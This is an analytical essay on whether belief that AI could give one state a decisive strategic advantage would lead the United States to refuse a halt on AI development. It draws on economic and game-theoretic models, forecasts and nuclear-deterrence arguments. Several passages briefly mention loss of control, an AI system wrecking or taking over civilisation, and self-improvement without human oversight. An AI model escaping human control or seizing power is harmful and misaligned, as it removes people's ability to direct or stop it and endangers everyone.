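# Decisive strategic advantage beliefs and a leading state's refusal to halt AI development

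## What is a decisive strategic advantage, and what would a halt ask of each state?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve ...", where "it" is the holder. Mateusz quotes this definition in an analysis for the research group Convergence Analysis. Being much stronger than an opponent is not enough. The United States was far stronger than North Vietnam and the Taliban but did not achieve its aims against either.

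The idea entered the wider debate about China in 2024, chiefly through essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. In its simplest form, the argument is that the first country with sufficiently powerful AI will determine everyone's future, so that country should be the United States. Other people want the United States and China to agree to halt the development of more capable AI, including superintelligence. People who think the first country to build such AI will rule the rest will judge that proposal very differently from people who think a close second will do nearly as well.

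Superintelligence here means AI, not yet built, that far exceeds human performance in nearly all intellectual work. The usual account of how it might arrive quickly is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. A developer with one AI system as good as its best scientist could run many copies of it, and the copies could think faster than people. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid progress that would follow if this loop took hold. People disagree about how rapid it would be. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, describes a view common in San Francisco that, past some threshold, an AI might need only weeks or hours to become a superintelligence.

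### The belief in four parts

Someone who thinks that a small national lead will grow into permanent dominance accepts four claims at once:

1. AI can speed up its own development.
2. The speed-up widens the leader's margin.
3. The margin becomes power over rivals.
4. That power lasts.

Each of these can fail even if everything above it on the list is true.

Nobody knows what recursive self-improvement needs in order to start, or where it stops. Mateusz lists both as open questions and also raises timing, because chance and politics would have a long time to change who leads if self-improvement took decades to produce results.

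Faster progress can widen or narrow the leader's margin. If China stays exactly six months behind on the same path and progress speeds up, the gap in ability grows because more progress happens in those six months. But if Chinese developers can copy American results, or start their own loop soon after, the gap may shrink in both ability and time. In the passage that the Lowy Institute reprints, Wang writes that Chinese laboratories would probably be well placed to follow closely behind an American superintelligence.

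A state with better AI would still have to turn it into power over another state, and Wang mentions two ways believers think this could happen. A superintelligence might find cyberattacks that cripple the adversary's military command, or it might advance its owner's science so far that no one could catch up. Mateusz doubts that even a huge technological gap guarantees control. He cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. The example is limited evidence because outsiders could take the island by force but have little to gain from it, as Mateusz partly concedes. It does show, though, that the word "dominate" is ambiguous. It can mean defeating a rival, or it can mean imposing one's values on the rival by means one considers morally acceptable, which is harder and is usually what American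 advocates of racing want.

Another question is how long the power would last. Wang compares it to the atomic bomb, which the United States built first but could not keep to itself. Roggeveen fairly replies that it mattered enormously who got the bomb first in the Second World War, and that coming second or third mattered less only in the Cold War. So a temporary lead can be decisive if a state uses it at once, but a state that waits has to keep its lead. The claim that the power would last therefore depends partly on what the leading state is willing to do in the months when no other state has the technology.

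Some people hold some of these claims without the others. Wang says he is sceptical only of the decisive strategic advantage, not of AI. It is also possible to think AI extremely dangerous but doubt that it will let anyone dominate the world. Mateusz argues that an AI system might be able to wreck or take over civilisation without being able to reliably shift the balance of power towards one country. The worst case is loss of control, in which no human group can direct or stop the AI, and it harms both states.

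Even together, the four claims are not enough to justify racing. Mateusz distinguishes two further judgements that the case requires. The first is that American dominance would be good, at least for the United States. The second is that racing remains the best way to achieve it once China has reacted, whether with a crash programme of its own or, in an extreme case, with a military strike before the Americans finish.

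### Who leads, and by how much

The United States leads in AI development, and China is its nearest rival. Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into a single index of ability. By that index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The newest government comparison of general ability puts a Chinese model about six months behind American ones. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, is similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. On cyber tasks, the closest American match dates from February 2026, four months before GLM-5.2. An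 earlier CAISI evaluation (2026) put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind.

The best-known Chinese models are open, meaning anyone can download their weights. Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones vary with what the tester measures. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks but only four to six months on public ones.

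In mid-July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model beat leading American systems in one set of coding tests, but a more careful estimate from the newsletter Interconnects put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from a much-debated six to nine. Government testers at Britain's UK AISI and the United States' CAISI found a wider gap in cyber operations. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models attacked a simulated company network, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

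The gap may have begun to widen again since then. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. According to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

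Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the lead, though anything from three to eight is defensible. These comparisons rest mostly on models that companies have released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller depending on what they have kept private. A lead of this size is nowhere near a decisive strategic advantage today, but the argument is about what it could become.

### Three things a halt could mean

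People who argue about a halt often have different agreements in mind.

Under a freeze, the United States would keep its lead of roughly six months but give up the chance to extend it. China would accept second place at the frontier in return for keeping the United States from pulling further ahead while the freeze lasts. The benefit to the leader would be limited because the two countries would keep competing in other areas. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of the two countries' positions, finds the clearest American advantage in hardware. China has the edge in energy, and its main effort goes into spreading cheap, good-enough AI through its economy and selling it abroad. That effort would matter more if neither country could build a better model.

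A halt could also be permanent, so that neither country ever builds superintelligence. For a leading state that believes in a decisive strategic advantage, this is the greater sacrifice, because it gives up the chance to gain that advantage. The trailing state gives up a smaller chance of gaining it, and no longer has to fear that the other side will. The agreement would have to stay in force after the governments that signed it are gone.

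Alternatively, both countries could keep building more capable AI, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Neither would renounce a decisive strategic advantage, since whichever is ahead when the slowdown ends may still gain one. The leader will therefore want to know whether its lead would survive.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, take up that problem for a case without any deal, in which American companies slow down on their own. What matters, they argue, is how large the gap would be after the slowdown. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that derives from the United States through such channels as smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a more capable one.

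The more China's AI progress derives from American systems, the more a slower American frontier would slow China too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American systems. An anonymous source gave some support for this by telling The Business Times that better American defences against distillation were partly to blame for the delay of Z.ai's next flagship model, though this is only one source on one model. If Chinese developers depend less on American work than the committee thinks, an American slowdown gives them time to narrow the gap.

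The strength of an objection depends on which of the three agreements it addresses. The worry that China would overtake the United States is serious for a slowdown, particularly one that only American companies observe. It has little force against a freeze that both sides can verify, because a country that has stopped development cannot overtake another. The objection that a halt throws away a historic opportunity applies fully to a permanent end and much less to a slowdown.

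### Three games

Whether two states can agree to stop depends on how each ranks the outcomes: both stop, both race, or one races while the other stops. Game theorists have named the common rankings, and three of them matter for a halt.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, yet each does better by racing, whatever the other does. For example, two fishing fleets that share a bay would both earn more over the years if both held back. But each does better by fishing hard whether or not the other does, so both fish hard and the fish run out.

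In a trust dilemma, which many authors call a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is sure the other will too. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers the stag and goes after the hare only if he doubts that the other will keep hunting the stag.

In a deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint. Similarly, a chess player who is a rook ahead turns down a draw because she expects to win, and a guarantee that her opponent would keep to it wouldn't change her mind.

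Each case needs a different remedy. Hunters need reassurance, and it may be enough for each to see that the other is still at his post. Fishing fleets need inspection and a penalty, since each would cheat even if it fully trusted the other. Neither remedy would work on the chess player, who would reject even a perfectly verified halt because she does not want what it offers. Only different terms, or a different view of her prospects, could change her mind. She might, for instance, accept an adjournment that leaves the rook on the board, which is roughly what a freeze would offer the United States.

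Washington and Beijing may rank the outcomes differently, and either can prevent an agreement by refusing it. A state's willingness to halt depends heavily on the winner's advantage, which is how much better it is to win the race than to lose it, leaving aside catastrophe. A state that believes the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage will see that difference as enormous. The risk of losing control of AI makes a halt more attractive, because it makes racing worse for both winner and loser.

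If the United States believes its lead will grow into lasting dominance, does it still have reason to accept a halt, even one it could verify perfectly? And if China fears that the United States will dominate it, does that fear make it more eager to stop the race or more determined to catch up first?

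## When would a small AI lead become lasting dominance?

America's lead of about six months can amount to a small gap in capability or a huge one, depending on how fast AI is improving. Suppose China reaches every level of ability exactly six months after the United States. If ability doubles every six months, American systems are always twice as capable as Chinese ones. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month lag covers six doublings, and American systems become 64 times as capable.

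A 64-fold gap could matter a great deal, but it lasts only as long as the fast progress does. Suppose American AI doubles every month for a year and then hits a limit, and China follows the same path six months later. American systems would be ahead for about 18 months, and then the two countries would be level. A fixed lag therefore gives the leading state only a temporary opening, unless progress continues at that speed indefinitely. For its dominance to last, the leader would have to use that opening to stop China from catching up, or the lag itself would have to grow.

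Self-improvement might even shrink the lag, because a copy of a model becomes more useful to a rival as AI gets better at making AI. Suppose an American company trains a model, which trains a better model, which trains a third that is better still. A Chinese company that gets hold of the third model can use it to train a fourth and move ahead, without paying to develop the earlier generations.

Companies can protect their lead by keeping their best models for their own researchers and selling weaker ones. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of its models so that competitors cannot train on it. Holding models back does not protect against theft, but it limits what rivals gain by copying released models, especially when progress is fast. If ability doubles every month and a company waits three months before each release, a rival that copies the released version perfectly still has a system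 only one-eighth as capable as the company's newest one.

### An economic model of a growing lead

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation, Sytsma (2026) used a mathematical model to work out when an early lead reinforces itself and when it fades. In Sytsma's definition, a leader has a decisive economic advantage when its gains fund further gains faster than the follower can catch up. The definition covers only the leader's resources, and Sytsma leaves open whether the leader could use them to coerce others.

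The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, in which AI can do any work that people can. It tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is the difference in how much of the economy's work the AI does, and the hardware gap is the difference in the chips and data centres available to run it. Sytsma measures each gap as a natural logarithm. A gap of 0 means that the two sides are level, 0.5 means that the leader is about 1.65 times ahead, and 4.6 means 100 times. Once any initial head start has faded, the gaps change each year according to three rules:

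- Change in the technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- Change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap, minus a penalty if deployment outruns hardware
- Change in the hardware gap = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

Sytsma always makes λz and λh negative, because leads in deployment and hardware tend to shrink as the follower invests. λx can be negative, meaning that knowledge leaks to the follower faster than the leader can build on it, or positive, meaning that better AI helps its owner make still better AI, which is recursive self-improvement.

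To see how much depends on λx, leave everything else out and start with a technology gap of 0.5. After t years the gap is 0.5 × e^(λx × t), where e is about 2.718. Five years produce these results:

| λx | Log gap after five years | Leader's technology compared with follower's |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.11 | about 1.1 times |
| 0 | 0.50 | about 1.65 times |
| +0.1 | 0.82 | about 2.3 times |
| +0.5 | 6.09 | about 440 times |

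Sytsma tested values of λx from −0.3 to +0.5. The lower limit comes from studies of how quickly the value of ordinary research wears off. The upper limit has no historical precedent, so Sytsma combined several estimates. AI software has been doubling in efficiency about every six months, or 1.4 log units a year, and automating AI research might make that four times as fast. Sytsma assumes half of the extra progress counts towards technology more broadly, and a quarter of that stays with the leader after leaks and imitation. That gives 0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5.

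There are two problems with this figure. First, it assumes that only the leader automates its research. If China does the same six months later, Chinese progress speeds up too, and the leader stops pulling away. Second, the calculation gives a steady speed, with the leader gaining about 0.5 log units each year, but Sytsma uses the result as λx, which multiplies the existing gap, so the leader gains faster the further ahead it already is. At a steady 0.5 a year, the same starting gap would become a 20-fold lead after five years, which is still enormous but far less than 440-fold. The advantage might compound, but this estimate isn't evidence that it would.

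A lead can also reinforce itself when λx is negative. The more widely AI is used, the more its developers learn from it (β), and the better it gets, the more widely people use it (ρ). If hardware is also plentiful, the gap keeps widening whenever β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. In one of Sytsma's examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and λx and λz are both −0.2, so β × ρ is 0.81 and λx × λz is 0.04. In another loop, a richer leader buys more chips, runs more AI and becomes richer again. Nobody knows what β and ρ would be for AI this advanced, and Sytsma tried the full range from 0 to 1.

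Because many of the numbers are guesses, Sytsma drew them at random 4,000 times and simulated each pair of economies for 20 years. The leader started three, six, 12 or 24 months ahead. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half the runs and slowly in the rest.

| Head start | Investment | Gaps close | Gaps widen, income gap under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
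| 3 months | fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
| 24 months | slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

The gaps close in about a fifth of runs, and the length of the head start hardly changes that share. It mainly affects how far ahead the leader gets within 20 years. A 100-fold income gap is extreme, because reaching it from parity in 20 years would require the leader's economy to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the middle group of runs, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher after 20 years.

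These shares depend on the range of λx values Sytsma tested, so they should not be read as a roughly even probability that a six-month lead becomes a 100-fold one. Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.3 to +0.5, so 62.5% of the draws were positive. With the other numbers in their tested ranges, a positive λx always makes the gaps widen in the end. Had the range been −0.3 to +0.1, only a quarter of the draws would have been positive, and many more runs would have ended with the two sides level.

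In this model, extreme dominance depends almost entirely on whether self-improvement favours whoever is ahead, as it does when λx is positive. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, so nearly four in five of those reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only about one in 18 of the 1,500 or so with a negative λx.

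Sytsma also let the follower respond once the leader's income was five times its own. In the toughest response, which Sytsma calls full-stack denial, the follower obstructs the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains and slows the leader's research. This averted a 100-fold gap in about 12% of the runs with self-improvement and 93% of those without it. Part of the difference arises because the response has little effect on λx, the parameter that matters most, lowering it by only 0.06 when it can be as high as 0.5. It is also hard to see how China could deny chips to the country that designs the best ones. Acting earlier works better, which is relevant to a trailing state deciding what to do while the gap is still small.

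### Does AI research feed on itself?

The main source for Sytsma's upper limit is Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report by Eth and Davidson. They ask what would happen if AI took over all AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Better AI would do the research faster, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each improvement takes more work than the last.

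Whether a small lead becomes lasting dominance depends on how much each doubling of research effort improves AI software. If it more than doubles the software's quality, progress accelerates, because better software acts as a larger research workforce and brings the next doubling sooner. If it less than doubles the quality, progress slows. Eth and Davidson found that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which suggests that progress would accelerate. AI could then become far more capable within months, even without new chips.

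Eth and Davidson discuss two practical obstacles, the computing power that experiments need and the months it can take to train a new generation of AI. They expect both to slow the process but probably not stop it, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past and could do so again.

Davidson has since considered another objection, that many new algorithms bring large gains only at large scale. In one invented example, a technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient but a very large one four times as efficient. If much past progress was like this, some of it depended on growing computing power, and that part would stop if computing power stopped growing. Davidson (2026) accepts in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this weakens the case, though probably only slightly. That answer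 relies on a guess about how AI companies measure their own progress, and Davidson asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because they are not yet sure how to make AI behave as intended. But an intelligence explosion driven by software would not necessarily help the leader stay ahead. A rival may need years to copy a chip factory, but it could get an algorithm by hiring someone who knows it or by discovering it independently.

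AI companies were still some way from full automation at the start of 2026. A forum post from early that year, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.4 times as fast in January and later about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. Using 1.6 instead of four in Sytsma's formula gives a λx of about 0.1, and the starting gap of 0.5 then grows to only a 2.3-fold lead in five years. Even this overstates the leader's advantage, because Chinese companies also use AI tools, and writing code faster does not speed up an experiment that is waiting for chips.

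But the estimate is already old. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. If they are right, governments may not know how far automation has gone until well after it has changed the pace of research.

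Forecasters disagree about how soon an intelligence explosion might come. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that one will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Patel, the podcaster who brought them together, expects superintelligence by 2030 and defends that forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026).

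Even Erdil's 20% is too high for a government to ignore. But none of these estimates is a forecast of American dominance. China could have an explosion after the United States does, and forecasts of when the first might happen are little help in estimating how long the second would take.

### What the trailing state can copy

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in AI capability would be decisive. If AI progress is a ladder, a state on rung 30 might easily overpower one on rung 15 without being able to overpower one on rung 29. To gain lasting dominance, the leader would then have to get many rungs ahead and stay there while its rival did everything possible to catch up, perhaps including sabotage.

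Theft is the quickest way for a rival to catch up. Security specialists use a five-level scale, where level five means keeping out the best-resourced state attackers even when the target is a top priority for them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that most estimates put AI companies at level two or three, and that no quick fix would raise them to four or five within a few months. An intelligence explosion might last only a few months, so it could end before security reached those levels.

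Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board and used to lead AI safety at the US government's AI institute, wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he warns in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), China could steal the superintelligence in the middle of the intelligence explosion.

Stealing an American model would close what Sytsma calls the technology gap but not the hardware gap, because China would still have fewer chips to run the model on. Kahl, in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), puts the American share of the world's AI computing power at roughly 70% and China's at about 10%, so Chinese companies could run only about a seventh as many copies. If those copies were doing AI research, the United States would have about seven times the workforce and would probably start to pull ahead again.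 Its research would not go seven times as fast, since extra researchers bring diminishing returns. China might also steal the next model.

Distillation gives the copier less than theft would, because it works only from the answers the better model gives its users. But it may still keep a follower close if each advance at the frontier costs more than the one before. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by Brundage and Werner that advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it, partly for this reason. Self-improvement could reverse that if each new model made the next one cheaper to develop.

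Open weights probably matter less, at least for now. The most capable American models are closed, and the best-known open ones are Chinese, so American companies can learn from them too. That would change if an American company released the weights of a model that could do AI research unaided.

Computing power is therefore the best reason to expect China's lag to grow. Washington has some control over it, but its policy has been inconsistent. Kahl wrote after the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad moved policy in the opposite direction.

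### Could better AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Even if American AI pulled far ahead, the United States would still have to turn that lead into power over China, which would partly require factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who think a country is unlikely to turn AI advances quickly into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons such as drones, which software cannot build by itself.

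Kahl likewise expects that an edge in one part of AI would not automatically carry over to others. The United States might lead in the most advanced models while China leads in putting slightly weaker ones into machines and factories. Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, thinks China might do better once computing power stops being the main bottleneck, unless the United States builds more power plants and revives its manufacturing.

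In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five separate AI races between the two countries, including one to bring AI into national security organisations. The country that reaches the frontier first wins only one of them. This describes today's competition well, but it is a weaker reply to someone who expects superintelligence. An AI that far exceeded human ability might help its owner win the other races too, though building things would still take time.

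Nuclear weapons are a more serious obstacle. James Fearon discusses them in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could destroy its cities, but a nuclear-armed state can destroy them even while losing on the battlefield. Its safety depends on a second-strike force, meaning weapons that would survive a surprise attack and could then be used to retaliate.

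To escape that threat, the leading state would need to either destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once or stop nearly all of them from reaching their targets. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to make either possible.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. Suppose a country has 100 such weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is only about 37%. With a 99.9% chance against each weapon, it rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of losing at least one city.

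An attacker would not know these percentages, because thousands of sensors, missiles and people would have to perform as intended in an operation that nobody could rehearse. A superintelligence might produce an estimate, but a president would have to risk American cities on it without any test that could confirm it. The defender can also make the attack harder by spreading decoys and choosing its movements at random.

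Believers in a decisive strategic advantage often suggest that an AI could use cyberattacks to take over or disable China's nuclear command, without needing to find every submarine. Fearon answers that a state can physically disconnect these systems from outside networks, and that most nuclear powers must already do this to some extent. A state can also send orders using printed tables of random codes, which no amount of computing power can break if the state keeps the tables secret and uses each code only once. A cyberattack would also probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy them or overthrow the government before the defender recovered.

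Missile defence has a different weakness, since a rival can deliver bombs without missiles. Even if AI made missile defence nearly perfect, a rival could smuggle small bombs into the country or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

Fearon admits some exceptions. An AI that could control the minds of enemy leaders or officers would defeat almost any precaution, though he regards such an AI as fanciful. A more realistic danger is a one-sided advantage in cyber operations. If one state could remove every intruder from its own military networks while disabling its enemy's, its conventional forces could become much more effective, at least for a while. He does not know whether that is feasible.

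Fearon's argument is weakest on timing, because it relies heavily on the defender's ability to respond. China could not build new submarines during an intelligence explosion that lasted six months, but it could quickly do simpler things, such as dispersing launchers, deploying decoys and disconnecting networks. The United States would need time as well, since it would have to build thousands of sensors or interceptors before even a brilliant design was useful. If the explosion stays mainly in software, China's existing submarines and launchers probably remain a deterrent throughout. A longer transformation that also automates factories is more dangerous for China, though it gives China more time to prepare.

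Leaders may see this differently. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe AI can do, so fear of a disarming strike could drive policy even if the strike were technically impossible.

### Outgrowing a rival

The leading state might not need to attack. Sytsma cites Davidson's 2025 argument that a country whose economy grew much faster than everyone else's could come to dominate through size alone. If the leader's income were 100 times its rival's and it spent a tenth of that on AI hardware, it would spend in one year what the rival's whole economy produced in ten. The rival could not invest enough to catch up.

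This is the most plausible route to lasting dominance, because it needs neither a surprise attack nor a perfect defence. But it is slow, and even in Sytsma's runs with self-improvement, the 100-fold gap took about ten years on average to appear. For most of that time, a leading state would have to keep its models secure, or at least keep a large advantage in chips. It would also have to keep control of its own AI, which Sytsma assumes it does, so the model leaves out the risk of losing control.

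A larger economy also gives a state only limited power over a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy and about 7% as many people as the United States. Despite its wealth, the United States cannot safely invade North Korea and has not persuaded its government to give up its nuclear weapons. When two nuclear powers confront each other over something vital, the outcome depends at least as much on which is willing to run the greater risk of nuclear war as on which is stronger. A rich state can still get its way on matters that its rival does not consider worth that risk, including who sets the rules of trade and whose technology other countries use. If China had secure nuclear-armed submarines and only a hundredth of America's income, it would be hard to invade and could refuse the demands it cared about most, but it would have little say in anything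 else.

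## Why would the belief make a leading state refuse a halt?

A government can refuse a halt without being certain that AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage. It only has to think lasting dominance is likely enough and valuable enough to outweigh the benefits of a halt.

Leopold Aschenbrenner makes the best-known case for refusing a halt in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 essay series. He expects superintelligence to give its owner billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, who could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. An American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting, and lost 292 people while killing at least 20,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence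 could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion.

The comparison depends on how fast military technology would improve. If a century of progress took a decade, ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of normal progress, matching the coalition's advantage over Iraq. America's current lead of about six months would amount to only five years. For six months to equal 20 years, military technology would have to advance 40 times as fast as normal, and factories would have to produce the new weapons as fast as AI designed them. Aschenbrenner also suggests shortcuts that need less manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down a rival's forces, or small swarms of drones that threaten its leaders. He thinks that better sensors and tiny drones could even destroy a nuclear deterrent, which James Fearon considers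 unlikely.

### Why a treaty might not hold

Aschenbrenner calls the hope of an international treaty on AI safety "fanciful". Governments would sign one only if they took superintelligence seriously, but a government that did would also see what it could win. It would realise, he writes, that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) This is his best point, and it means that advocates of a halt cannot persuade a president merely by proving how powerful AI will become, because a president who is frightened by the proof may also be tempted to build such AI first.

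Aschenbrenner also expects states to cheat on a halt. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could have gained much by secretly building a few hundred more. If both had cut to zero, the first to build ten bombs in secret could have threatened the other without fear of retaliation. He thinks a halt on AI would be as fragile as a world with zero bombs. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a state could gain a decisive advantage by working in secret for a few months.

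*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of restraint between two countries, similarly finds that an agreement holds only while each side still has time to answer a secret advance. Suppose two countries stop at the same level, one secretly resumes, and inspectors take three months to find out. By then, the country that resumed is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival if AI doubles in ability every six months, and eight times as capable if AI doubles every month. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion therefore has good reason to demand much faster detection than someone who does not.

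*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes and disputes a related argument by Hunter Ash. A country can build nuclear weapons without using them, so each side can keep enough to retaliate. Ash thinks that building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so a country that honours a halt has nothing to fire back if its rival builds one. But that country still has its nuclear weapons, so Ash's argument works only if the rival's AI can overcome them.

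Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of perhaps two years, spend part of it on safety, and offer China a deal once an American victory is certain. Under that deal, China would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference. But he also writes that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. The present lead is much closer to two months than to two years, so the United States does not have the lead that his alternative to a treaty requires.

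### Greed, urgency and dread

The case for refusing a halt combines several motives, and a halt does not affect them all in the same way.

One reason is the size of the prize. A government might give up the race to avoid a small risk of catastrophe if winning only meant selling more software, but it might run a much larger risk if winning meant dominating every rival for good. This motive applies even to a halt that nobody could break.

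A government may also feel that it must use its lead before the lead disappears. Aschenbrenner expects a limited window before whoever is ahead pulls away for good. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a leader will lose its lead if it develops AI more slowly than the follower's own research advances, unless it finishes first. But a leader that pauses keeps its lead for longer than the size of the gap suggests, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. This urgency is a stronger reason to refuse a one-sided pause than a shared freeze.

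A leading state might also refuse a halt because it fears losing to a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes the extreme case, in which leaders regard the loss of sovereignty as worse than shared destruction, and the threat of shared destruction no longer deters them. This fear makes more sense as a reason to refuse a halt that might fail, since a rival could not pull ahead under a halt that worked.

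### How much worse is second place?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, work out when a larger prize makes restraint collapse. Two countries each choose between careful development and accelerated development, which puts less effort into reducing risk. The model has four quantities:

- A is what a country gains by developing AGI first.
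- B is what it gains by coming second.
- x is the chance that a careful country still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is always less than 0.5.
- c is the cost that both countries bear if either accelerates, because rushed AGI is more dangerous.

When both make the same choice, each has an even chance of coming first. If both are careful, each can therefore expect 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating alone pays when:

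(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better first place is than second. Suppose that A is 100, x is 0.3 and c is 10. If second place is worth 20, the left side is 0.2 × 80, or 16, which exceeds 10. If second place is worth 80, the left side is 0.2 × 20, or only 4. Each country's expected payoffs are then:

| This country's situation | Second place worth 20 | Second place worth 80 |
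|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 90 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 84 |
| It is careful and its rival accelerates | 34 | 76 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 80 |

When second place is worth 20, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by accelerating whatever the other does, but both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get if both were careful. When second place is worth 80, a country that expects its rival to be careful does best by being careful too. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, which is another name for a trust dilemma. The switch between the two games happens when second place is worth 50. Believing in a decisive strategic advantage amounts to believing that second place is worth far less than first, so the belief can turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma even if the danger stays the same.

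The model also covers a race that lasts many rounds, with smaller gains from ordinary AI along the way. In the left-hand column, accelerating alone brings a net gain of 6 in the round when AGI arrives. Suppose that careful development earns 1 more in every round when AGI does not arrive. Careful development is then the better choice if the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below one in seven. A government that thinks AGI is imminent has less reason to be patient, even if winning is worth no more. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does, but that threat no longer deters anyone once a country has won.

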